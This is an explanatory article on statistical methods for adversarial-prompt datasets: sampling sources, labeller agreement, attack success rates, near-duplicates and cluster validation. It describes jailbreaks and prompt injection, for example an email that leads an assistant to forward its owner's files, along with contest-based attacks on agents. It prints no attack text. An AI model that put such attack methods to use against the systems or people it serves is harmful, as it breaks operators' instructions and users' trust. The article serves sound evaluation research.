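# Statistical validation and reproducibility of findings from adversarial-prompt datasets

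## What are adversarial-prompt datasets, and what conclusions are drawn from them?

A large language model is a program that answers or continues text, and the text a person gives it is a prompt. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and operators, the companies that build products on those models, add their own instructions. An adversarial prompt is a prompt written to make a model break the developer's rules or the operator's instructions. Researchers, companies and government institutes collect these prompts into adversarial-prompt datasets, which range from dozens to hundreds of thousands of prompts and usually include labels for what each prompt attempts or whether it worked.

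The best-known kind of adversarial prompt is the jailbreak, which tries to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A jailbreak normally disguises a plain harmful request, called the base prompt, or wraps it in other text. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) reserve the term "prompt injection" for text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. Examples include an email that gets an AI assistant to forward its owner's files and a message that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, even though no safety training forbids that recommendation. Much of the material in these datasets comes from red teaming, in which people or automated tools deliberately probe a system for undesirable behaviour.

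Researchers use the datasets to argue that prompts fall into groups, that certain prompts are suspicious, or that a model or an attack has a given success rate. Each conclusion generalizes from the prompts in the dataset to a larger population, and how far it can generalize depends on where the prompts came from.

### Where the prompts come from

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language-model safety, a wider class that also includes tests for social bias, and counted 70 that were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. For *HarmBench*, a typical hand-written benchmark, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) condensed the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies into one summary, then wrote 510 harmful behaviours that they judged to violate laws or widely held norms. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper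 on repairing the safety of modified open models, still includes the benchmark among its tests. Such a dataset can represent the harms that its writers considered and those policies covered, but it cannot show how often people ask for them, because the requests were not drawn from actual traffic.

Other datasets are collected from forums and prompt-sharing sites. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, three websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, largely by users' tags. The dataset consists of prompts that somebody thought worth publishing, so attacks that failed or that their inventors kept private are mostly missing.

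Datasets from competitions include failed attacks as well as successful ones. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Such entries represent what motivated people write under a contest's rules, prizes and feedback. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a later contest with 464 participants. Because contestants saw more of the target's situation than a real attacker usually would, the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as a measure of how often attacks occur in the world. They also suspect that a few skilled entrants had a large effect on the totals.

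Language models write adversarial prompts too. Of the 102 datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* review that appeared from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of machine-generated text. Röttger and colleagues cite 200 harmful questions that Shaikh and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5. Such a set is a sample of what the model would write if run repeatedly with the same instruction and settings, so it cannot show whether human attackers write similar prompts.

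Logs of real use come closest to everyday traffic. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts that users typed into a public chatbot demo over two weeks in spring 2023, and found that 1.75% were jailbreaks. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released 1,039,785 conversations from a free service whose users had agreed to be recorded. Despite its size, this log represents only one service and the people willing to use it on those terms. It also contains many repeated prompts. The most frequent of the well-known jailbreak texts appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

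Both the forum collection and the *ToxicChat* log contain prompts from 2023, but jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the first and 1.75% of the second. These figures are compatible because Shen and colleagues collected prompts from places where people trade jailbreaks, including a Reddit community dedicated to them, whereas Lin and colleagues took a random sample of one chatbot's users. Many other datasets mix prompts of different origins, which makes it hard to name a population they represent. The 313 prompts in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) are partly hand-written, partly machine-generated and partly taken from older benchmarks, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built new prompts from jailbreak tactics found in real use.

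### Clusters, flags and success rates

An invented example shows how the three kinds of conclusion arise. A researcher reads 20 prompts from a chatbot's log and labels 8 as attacks and 12 as ordinary requests.

She begins by looking for groups. For each prompt she computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together, and she runs a clustering algorithm, which sorts nearby points into clusters. It returns three:

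- five attacks that all use the same role-play story
- seven prompts about medicines, of which three are attacks and four are ordinary questions
- eight ordinary requests for help with writing

The medicine cluster is a reason to hesitate before concluding that role-play attacks are a natural type, because there the algorithm grouped prompts by topic and mixed attacks with harmless questions. Damianakis and Psounis point to the cause: a general-purpose embedding places text by its meaning, which may not match how an attack is constructed.

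Next she tries a detector, a program that scores incoming prompts as suspicious or not. Its decision that a prompt is malicious is a flag. The detector flags nine of the 20 prompts, and a two-by-two table sets the flags against her labels:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 6/8, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary prompts that it flags, here 3/12, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 6/9, or 67%. People easily confuse TPR and precision, which have the same numerator, but a security team uses TPR to see how many attacks it is missing and precision to see how much of its time false alarms will waste. Calculating all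 three figures means treating the researcher's labels as correct, but labels can be flawed. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, traces much of the disagreement over *ToxicChat*'s labels to a mismatch between what a prompt intends and what the response contains.

Finally, she sends a model the eight attacks, each built on a different base prompt, and collects one response to each. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each response counts as a successful attack, and here it counts two. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of base prompts on which the attack succeeds according to the judge, in this case 2/8, or 25%. This is the one-shot ASR because each base prompt got a single response. The ASR depends on the judge's rule as well as the model's behaviour. *Safety Direction Adapter* instructs the *HarmBench* judge to put any response that does not clearly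 refuse under "success", so a rambling non-answer can count the same as full compliance.

Abdelnabi and colleagues drew all three kinds of conclusion from their contest. One clustering method sorted the distinct prompts into 500 clusters; another found 198 and left 92,615 prompts, 45% of the total, in no cluster at all. Detectors that read only the text of an email caught 60–68% of the attacks. As for success, about 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant call the forbidden tool, and about 3,000 both did so and slipped past the defences. The success rate per distinct prompt is therefore 14% or 1.4%, depending on which event counts as success. (The target models date from 2024, so these numbers illustrate the counting and say little about current systems.)

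### What the numbers estimate

The 25% in the example describes eight prompts, one model and one set of responses, but few readers are interested in those eight prompts in particular. The estimand is the quantity in the wider population that a measured number is meant to estimate, such as the probability that an attack drawn at random from this chatbot's traffic succeeds on one try. The measured 25% is the estimate. A reader who takes it as the success rate of jailbreaks in general is using the same estimate for a different estimand, and eight prompts from one log are poor evidence for that general rate.

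Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use an imaginary clinical trial to explain the step from observed rates to a general claim. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe only the patients in the trial, so the claim that the new treatment is better for other patients needs a further argument. They hold that claims about attack success rates (ASRs) need the same argument, which requires a more formal treatment when two rates are compared.

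A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for sampling chance. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the quantity being estimated 95% of the time. For two successes in eight, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives an interval from 7% to 59%. For 200 successes in 800, it gives 22% to 28%. Both calculations assume independent draws, but five of the eight attacks in the example share one story, so even the 7% to 59% interval is probably too narrow.

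Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity, and worry more about validity. A measurement is reliable if it shows little random variation, and valid if it measures the right thing. In their deliberately silly example, undesirable behaviour is defined as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge applying this precise definition would almost always give consistent results, but they would have nothing to do with safety. Collecting 10,000 more responses would shrink the confidence interval around the hibiscus rate without making the rate any more relevant.

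### Three senses of reproducibility

When researchers say that a finding reproduces, they may mean any of three things. The most modest is that someone who repeats the analysis on the same data gets the same result. A colleague given the 20 prompts, the flags and the judge's verdicts should arrive at the same 75%, 67% and 25%. If she doesn't, the arithmetic is wrong or a step is missing from the write-up.

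Rerunning the experiment is more demanding. The colleague sends the eight attacks to the model again, and because most systems choose their words partly at random, she may well count one success or three. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) therefore warn that an attack success rate (ASR) is specific to the session that produced it, and suggest repeated runs to get a usable rough estimate.

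Huang and colleagues reported that certain decoding configurations, the settings that govern how randomly a model picks its words, made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues could not test this on logged data, so they reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models from 2023, with the same 100 base prompts but 49 responses per prompt from each of 49 configurations. The one-shot attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. Much of the reported effect came from counting a prompt as a success if any one of its many responses succeeded.

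In the most demanding sense, a result is reproducible if it appears again in new data, such as fresh prompts collected from the same chatbot or a different one. Lin and colleagues give a small example. They labelled 7.22% of a trial batch of 720 prompts as toxic, and 7.10% of the full set of 10,166. The similar figures are reassuring about their labelling, but they don't show whether the result holds for other chatbots, because both come from the same demo.

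There is also less new data than the number of datasets suggests, and a finding that appears in two datasets may come from the same prompts. According to Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Ten of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said they reuse existing datasets and benchmarks.

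### Existence proof and measurement

Some conclusions don't need statistical validation. If one prompt makes a model do what its developer forbids, the model has a weakness, regardless of the sample's size or how it was drawn. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. It requires only that the prompt really succeeded, which a competent person can usually check by reading the response.

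Claims about rates, rankings or trends need more support than a claim that an attack can succeed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, and one confirmed success per model is enough to show that. They also report success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ranking the models' robustness by these rates assumes that the models faced comparable attacks, although contestants could switch between them freely. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. The overall rate also depends on the denominator. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the entries that contestants submitted for judging.

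The invented dataset shows how easily a ranking can arise by chance. Suppose both successes came from the role-play cluster, so that role-play attacks succeeded in two cases out of five and the others in none out of three. There are 28 ways to place two successes among eight prompts, and in 10 of them both land among the five role-play prompts. Chance alone would therefore produce this apparent advantage 36% of the time. A trend can also arise by chance, and measuring one requires the prompts, the judge and the model's settings to stay comparable between the two dates.

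Failed attempts do not prove that a weakness is absent, even though a single success proves that it exists. If an attack succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, the probability that 20 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Twenty failures are therefore evidence against a high success rate, but they do not show that the rate is zero.

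## How much noise is in the prompts and their labels?

A success rate or a detector's score can be wrong because the dataset contained errors before any model was tested. Some errors come from where the researchers looked for prompts, and others come from the labels. Repeated or omitted prompts also distort the results.

### Who is sampled

The share of jailbreaks in a collection can depend on its mix of sources. Of the 14 sources that Shen and colleagues used, one open dataset of 50 prompts contained no jailbreaks, while in five others every prompt counted as a jailbreak. The two largest sources, the prompt-sharing websites AIPRM and FlowGPT, supplied 12,684 prompts, of which 430 were jailbreaks. Excluding these two sites would raise the share of jailbreaks from 9.3% to 40% (975 of the remaining 2,456 prompts).

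A few contributors can also have a large influence. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared just one, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days and averaged nine each. Those 28 accounts produced about 250 prompts, so close to a fifth of all the jailbreaks reflect their habits of phrasing.

The sources also changed over time. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks, and from September, websites supplied more than 75%. If jailbreaks grew longer during 2023, attackers may have changed their methods, or the collection may have shifted to a site where people post longer prompts. Comparing dates within a single platform would separate the two explanations, but some platforms don't cover the whole period. For example, JailbreakChat, one of the websites, stopped updating after May 2023.

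Hand-written benchmarks have a narrower range. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, observe that the common ones consist mostly of short, single-turn requests in English. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted the most frequent phrases in *HarmBench* and in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and found many that make bad intent explicit, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely write this way, but phrase counts from benchmarks cannot establish this without a sample of real attackers' prompts for comparison.

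### What agreement between labellers proves

Shen and colleagues used different rules for each source to label prompts as jailbreaks. On FlowGPT they accepted the users' "jailbreak" tag, on AIPRM they looked for the word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text, and on one Reddit forum they treated every submission as a prospective jailbreak. Such rules can produce both false positives and false negatives. For example, a prompt that instructs a model to resist jailbreaks would match the AIPRM rule, and an attack that its author never tagged on FlowGPT would be labelled a regular prompt.

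To look for mistakes, they randomly drew 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular prompts, and three people independently labelled each one. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more labellers, was 0.925. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

This result shows that the three labellers understood the distinction in much the same way and applied it consistently, but not that the tags were right. Kappa could have been this high even if all three had judged the same 40 of the 200 tagged jailbreaks to be ordinary prompts. The share of tags that the labellers overturned would measure the tags' accuracy more directly, but the labellers could also be wrong, since people with similar training can make the same mistake.

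A check of 200 regular prompts is also too small to reliably detect rare misses among the 13,735 in the collection. Even if the labellers had found no jailbreaks in the 200, the upper 95% limit on the true share of hidden jailbreaks would be 1.5%, or about 200 unlabelled jailbreaks beside the 1,405 labelled ones.

For two labellers the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of prompts to which both raters gave the same label. The term pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

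Consider two invented sets of 100 prompts. In both, the labellers disagree about ten prompts.

| | Both say attack | Only the first says attack | Only the second says attack | Both say ordinary | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Attacks rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the first set, each labeller marks half the prompts as attacks, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second, each marks 10% as attacks. Two people who call nearly every prompt ordinary will agree on most of them whatever the prompts contain, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, although the labellers agreed on 90 prompts in both sets.

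This fall in kappa reflects a real difficulty in identifying the rare class, so it is a mistake to disregard it as a paradox, as people sometimes do. In the second set, at least one labeller called 15 prompts attacks, but both labellers did so for only five of them. In the first set, they agreed on 45 out of 55. The 90% agreement hides this difference.

Kappa depends on the proportion of attacks in a dataset, so values from datasets with different proportions are not directly comparable. The 0.925 comes from a sample with equal numbers of tagged jailbreaks and regular prompts. If half of those 400 prompts really were jailbreaks, and each labeller erred independently on about 1.9% of prompts of either kind, the expected kappa would be 0.925. With the same error rate, the labellers would score about 0.81 on a random sample of the whole collection, where 9.3% of prompts are jailbreaks, and about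 0.46 on a log like *ToxicChat*, where 1.75% are. A study should therefore publish the counts behind its kappa, or at least report agreement separately for attacks and ordinary prompts.

### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

A dataset may include prompts that don't belong in it, even when labellers agree perfectly about what each prompt asks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read prompts from a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, with ten prompts for each of 16 categories of violation based on five companies' usage policies. The adult-content prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not appear to break any of the policies.

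They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their tests. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. Another reader might classify some of the seven borderline prompts differently. Many of the prompts ask whether a model *can* do something forbidden, so a truthful "yes" would count as a successful attack even if the model then did nothing. Some leave out details that a real violation would require. One asks for campaign materials without saying that the campaign is political, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. The researchers examined only ten of the 160 prompts in detail, so this doesn't give an error rate for the whole set.

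Prompts like these raise the baseline success rate, the share of base prompts that a model answers with no attack applied. Chu and colleagues reported baselines from 31% to 52% on the 160 prompts, and from 80% to 94% in some categories. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and these figures are included only to illustrate the measurement. A high baseline may mean that a model is unsafe or that it is properly answering harmless questions.

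The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let *m* be the share of harmless prompts in the set, and suppose the model answers all of them. Let *h* be the share of the truly harmful prompts that it also answers. Then

baseline = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

If *m* is 27% and *h* is only 5%, the baseline is 31%, six times the rate on the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts also make an attack look less effective than it is. An attack that raises *h* from 5% to 50% multiplies the true rate by ten, but the measured rate only about doubles, from 31% to 64%. The distortion is worse when a study compares categories that contain different shares of harmless prompts. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, since most of the category's prompts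 do not clearly ask for anything banned.

AdvBench has a milder version of the problem. Beyer and colleagues point to its questions about drugs that are legal in some places and illegal in others, which some developers may not want their models to refuse. They would restrict such datasets to content that most or all developers prohibit, which would make comparisons between models fairer but would leave out harms on which developers differ. The opposite error occurs in datasets of harmless prompts that test whether models refuse too much. One includes a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A model that refuses it scores lower, although its developer may well have wanted a refusal.

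### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Kappa counts every disagreement as error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement, each with its own remedy. Raters may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's prompt instead of the model's reply, which better training and quality control can fix. The policy may be vague, for instance if it bans offensive language without saying whether a quotation in a history lesson counts, and then it needs rewriting. Or raters may understand both the task and the policy but disagree about what is harmful. Training can't remove that disagreement, so the dataset's makers have to decide whose views the label should represent. The last two causes are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

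A majority vote gives the same kind of label in all three cases. Asking raters for their reasons is expensive and not very reliable, so Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each rater's past labels, using a list of 483 concepts that a text may contain, such as ammunition. The fitted model shows which concepts lead that rater to say "unsafe". When the raters were themselves language models, the fitted models reproduced more than 80% of their labels. That is accurate enough to suggest where two raters disagree, but it leaves a fair number of individual judgments unexplained.

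The most direct evidence on differing values comes from studies with far more raters than usual. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age group and ethnicity. They rated the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation still had 104 ratings, while most projects collect three to five. A safety expert also labelled each conversation.

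The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would probably be more evenly split, so it is more likely that the experts, who also write the guidelines, applied a stricter standard than the public did. The 34% rate shouldn't be expected elsewhere, because Aroyo and colleagues balanced the sample between conversations already labelled safe and unsafe, and because the raters judged replies, which raises separate problems.

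With the usual three raters, a contested prompt gets its label partly by luck. Suppose 40% of a population would call a prompt unsafe. A majority of three people drawn at random will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, while a majority of 104 will do so less than 2% of the time. A second team of three might therefore reverse the label even if nobody on either team made an error.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate each of 150 prompts, rather than replies, for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of existing prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, and the researchers selected mostly from the middle levels, where they expected people to differ. Raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Because of how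 the prompts were selected, the study doesn't show how much disagreement a typical dataset contains.

They also tested what predicts a rating. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involve harm to children or criminal activity, explained 27% of the variance. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model allowed traits to interact. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits what traits could explain. Raters can still disagree widely, but age, education and politics poorly predict how a particular person will rate a prompt, so a demographically balanced panel of five could miss much of the disagreement. For borderline prompts, it seems safer to recruit more raters and publish the spread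 of their ratings along with the majority label.

### Repeated prompts

Near-duplicates are prompts that differ only in small details. A success rate that includes them rests on less independent evidence than the number of prompts suggests, and copies that appear in both the training and test data can inflate a detector's score. Correcting for near-duplicates requires finding them first, and the number found depends on the method.

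Exact hashing is the simplest way to find duplicate prompts. A hash function converts each prompt into a short code, and identical prompts always produce the same code, so a program can quickly check for matches. Researchers usually convert the text to lower case and strip the spaces first, but changing one word still produces a different code, so hashing misses near-duplicates. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, contains 200 harmful queries with no exact duplicates even after such cleaning, yet many are nearly the same.

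Overlap between n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or characters, catches these cases. The usual score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams two texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both. "Write a poem about rain" and "write a poem about snow" each contain four pairs of adjacent words. They share three of the five distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.6. "Compose some verses on rainfall" shares no pair with the first sentence and scores 0, although it asks for almost the same thing.

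In *FUSE*, matching on runs of eight characters with a threshold of 0.80 marks 38 of the 200 queries as redundant, which leaves 162. All 38 come from one of the four sources, a set of 66 questions about laboratory protocols that falls into only 28 groups. More than half of that source is redundant and none of the other three is, which the overall rate of 19% does not show.

Comparing every pair of texts becomes slow in a large collection. The 15,140 prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered form about 115 million pairs. MinHash compresses each text's n-grams into a short signature, and a program can estimate how much two texts overlap from their signatures. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a fact-checking project, used MinHash to remove near-duplicates but needed a second method for paraphrases.

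The second method compares embeddings, and its standard score is the cosine similarity, cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It can match "compose some verses on rainfall" with "write a poem about rain". It also helps with the opposite error, in which n-gram overlap treats prompts as copies because they share a template. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts for image generators, uses embeddings for this reason, since many of its machine-written prompts had the same sentence pattern but different content. Harmful prompts can share a template too. Beyer and colleagues mention a dataset with 20 questions that all ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. Whether to count those as 20 separate tests or as variants of one test depends on what the study is meant to measure.

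Either method can fail if it is applied to the wrong part of the attack. *PHANTOM* (2026) contains nearly 30,000 attacks on models that read both images and text, built from 7,826 distinct harmful intents. One type of attack puts the harmful content in the image and uses a fixed text template, so comparing the texts would show nearly 100% similarity between unrelated requests. The researchers left that type out of their duplicate count.

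The threshold can matter more than the method. Golchin and Wetter counted a prompt as duplicated if it reached a given similarity with at least one other prompt in the dataset. The same 520 prompts of AdvBench gave these results:

| Similarity threshold | Share of AdvBench prompts with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 89% |
| 0.95 | over 45% |
| 0.99 | over 11% |

Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for near-duplicates, so they ran the same count on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.85, only about 6% of those problems had a near-duplicate. *HarmBench* was much less repetitive than AdvBench: 16% of its prompts had a near-duplicate, against 3.5% of the problems in its own mathematics sample. The comparison is strong evidence that AdvBench is repetitive, but weaker evidence that 89% of its prompts test the same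 harms, because short requests written in one style will resemble each other even when they concern different crimes. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, a company that sells data labelling and has an interest in showing that free datasets are poor.

The counting rule also affects the duplicate rate. *FUSE* counts 38 redundant queries after keeping one representative of each group. Golchin and Wetter's rule counts the representatives as duplicates too, which raises the figure for the same queries to 48. A duplicate rate therefore needs its similarity measure, threshold and counting rule beside it. The threshold can also vary with the purpose. *DecomposeRL* removes training claims that have a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to an earlier one, to keep the training set varied, but requires 0.90 before it treats a training claim as a copy of a test claim. For a dataset of attacks, a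 sensible way to choose a threshold is to read a sample of pairs at several thresholds and note where they stop being the same request.

### Prompts left out

Researchers often test an attack on only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues cite six papers from 2023 and 2024 that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Two of the six share authors with their own paper. They write that in many cases the selection criteria and the chosen prompts are poorly documented or not documented at all. Their examples show that well-known work uses small subsets, but they do not count how many papers in the field do so.

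Researchers can have good reasons for using a subset. One common automated attack, at its default settings, runs the target model 256,000 times for every prompt, and few university groups have the computing power to do this for hundreds of prompts. Other researchers want harder examples or want to remove bad ones, such as the harmless questions about dating apps. But each selection rule changes the result, and a reader who does not know the rule cannot tell in which direction.

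Suppose an attack succeeds on 160 of 400 prompts, or 40%. One researcher drops 100 prompts that no attack has ever broken, because they cannot distinguish between methods, and reports 160 out of 300, or 53%. Another drops 80 prompts that the model answers even without an attack, because success on them doesn't show that the attack works. If the attack succeeded on all 80, this researcher reports 80 out of 320, or 25%. Both rules are defensible, but they give different success rates for the same responses.

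Removing raters involves a similar choice. Aroyo and colleagues excluded people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Most of them were probably careless, but a person who sincerely considered all 350 conversations safe would also have been excluded. Because the researchers published the criteria and kept the excluded ratings in the dataset, anyone who doubts the decision can repeat the analysis with all 123 raters.

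Readers can't make this check if a paper doesn't document which subset of prompts it used. Later researchers must also rerun every earlier attack on their own selection before they can compare results. Beyer and colleagues recommend using the full dataset where possible, and otherwise a small fixed subset that the dataset's makers define in advance. A list of the prompts used would be enough to show readers what was left out.

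## How can one tell whether clusters of prompts are real?

Researchers who sort adversarial prompts into clusters may claim only that the clusters make a large collection easier to browse, or they may make the stronger claim that the clusters correspond to distinct types of attack, which other researchers would find in other collections. A clustering algorithm produces the same kind of output in either case, so the stronger claim needs support from further tests.

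### How the usual steps can create groups

A typical study computes an embedding for each prompt, compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions, runs a clustering algorithm, and names the clusters. Each step can produce groups that have nothing to do with how the attacks work.

An embedding reflects many features of a text, including its subject, language, length and wording. If one of these varies more than the attack strategy does, it will shape the clusters. Twenty role-play attacks in English and twenty in Turkish may form two clusters, and so may forty attacks that use the same trick but come from two templates. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system that gives analysts some control over this. A language model answers a chosen question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and the system embeds that answer instead of the conversation.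 The same conversations can therefore form different clusters if the analyst asks about the user's prompting style instead.

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers often reduce them to two for plotting. UMAP, a widely used program, links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points on a plane so that linked points attract each other and the rest repel. The plot shows fairly well which prompts are close neighbours, but the width of the gaps between groups is a much less reliable guide to how different they are. UMAP can also break a continuous spread of points into separate islands, which may change with the settings or the random seed. It is safer to treat an island as a hypothesis and test it in the original dimensions.

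Overlap on a two-dimensional plot can also mislead. Shen and colleagues compressed 384 dimensions to two and saw that most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games and characters. They read those ordinary prompts and found that many also ask the chatbot to play a role, so the resemblance is real. But groups that overlap on the plot may be separate in a dimension it discards, so the plot alone can't show that a detector would fail to tell them apart.

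In k-means, the most common clustering algorithm, the user chooses a number *k*, and the program places *k* centres so that each point lies as near as possible to one of them. It always returns *k* clusters, even if the data have no structure. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts whose lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 words, and she asks for two clusters based on length. The program will split the range at about 500 words and put prompts of 500 and 501 words into different clusters. A language model might then name the clusters "concise attacks" and "elaborate attacks", and a reader could not tell from those names that the lengths form an unbroken range.

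Some algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, look for dense regions and can leave the points between them unclustered as noise, although they can also find dense patches that arose by chance. Tamkin and colleagues chose k-means while acknowledging that chatbot conversations form a continuum without clear boundaries. They use the clusters to divide that continuum into neighbourhoods, which is reasonable for browsing.

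### Silhouette width

The silhouette width measures how clearly clusters are separated. For each prompt *i*, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the prompt lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on the border, and a negative value suggests it is in the wrong cluster. Researchers usually report the average over all prompts.

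In the example of the evenly spread lengths, a prompt of 250 words has an average distance of 125 words to its own cluster and 500 to the other, so its silhouette is (500 − 125) / 500 = 0.75. Prompts near the cut score about 0. The average over all 1,000 prompts is 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.5 indicates reasonable structure, but these data contain no clusters.

The silhouette can also be low when the groups are real. In a paper on biomedical data, *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that it favours compact, well-separated and roughly round clusters. A family of attacks that changed gradually from one version to the next might score badly because it forms a long chain with its ends far apart.

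### Stability under resampling

If a cluster reflects something lasting in the data, it should survive small changes to them. To test this, a researcher draws a bootstrap sample, which contains as many prompts as the original dataset but picks them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. She clusters the sample and, for each original cluster, finds the new cluster that overlaps with it most. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, which also serves to compare the n-grams of two texts:

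J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here *A* contains the members of the original cluster that the sample happened to include, and *B* contains the members of the new cluster.

Suppose the original cluster has 40 prompts, of which 25 are in the sample. The best-matching new cluster has 30 prompts, and 22 of them are among those 25. The two sets together contain 25 + 30 − 22 = 33 different prompts, so the overlap is 22/33, or 0.67. The researcher repeats the sampling and clustering perhaps 100 times and averages the overlap for each original cluster.

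By convention, a cluster counts as stable if its average overlap across runs is at least 0.75. Two clusters of equal size with that overlap share about 86% of their members. The threshold is a rule of thumb with no known error rate, and very large clusters can pass it by chance. If a cluster holds 90% of all prompts and the next run puts a random 90% into one cluster, the expected overlap is 0.81/0.99, or about 0.82. Reports should therefore give each cluster's size beside its average, and a comparison with random clusters of the same sizes is more informative than a fixed threshold.

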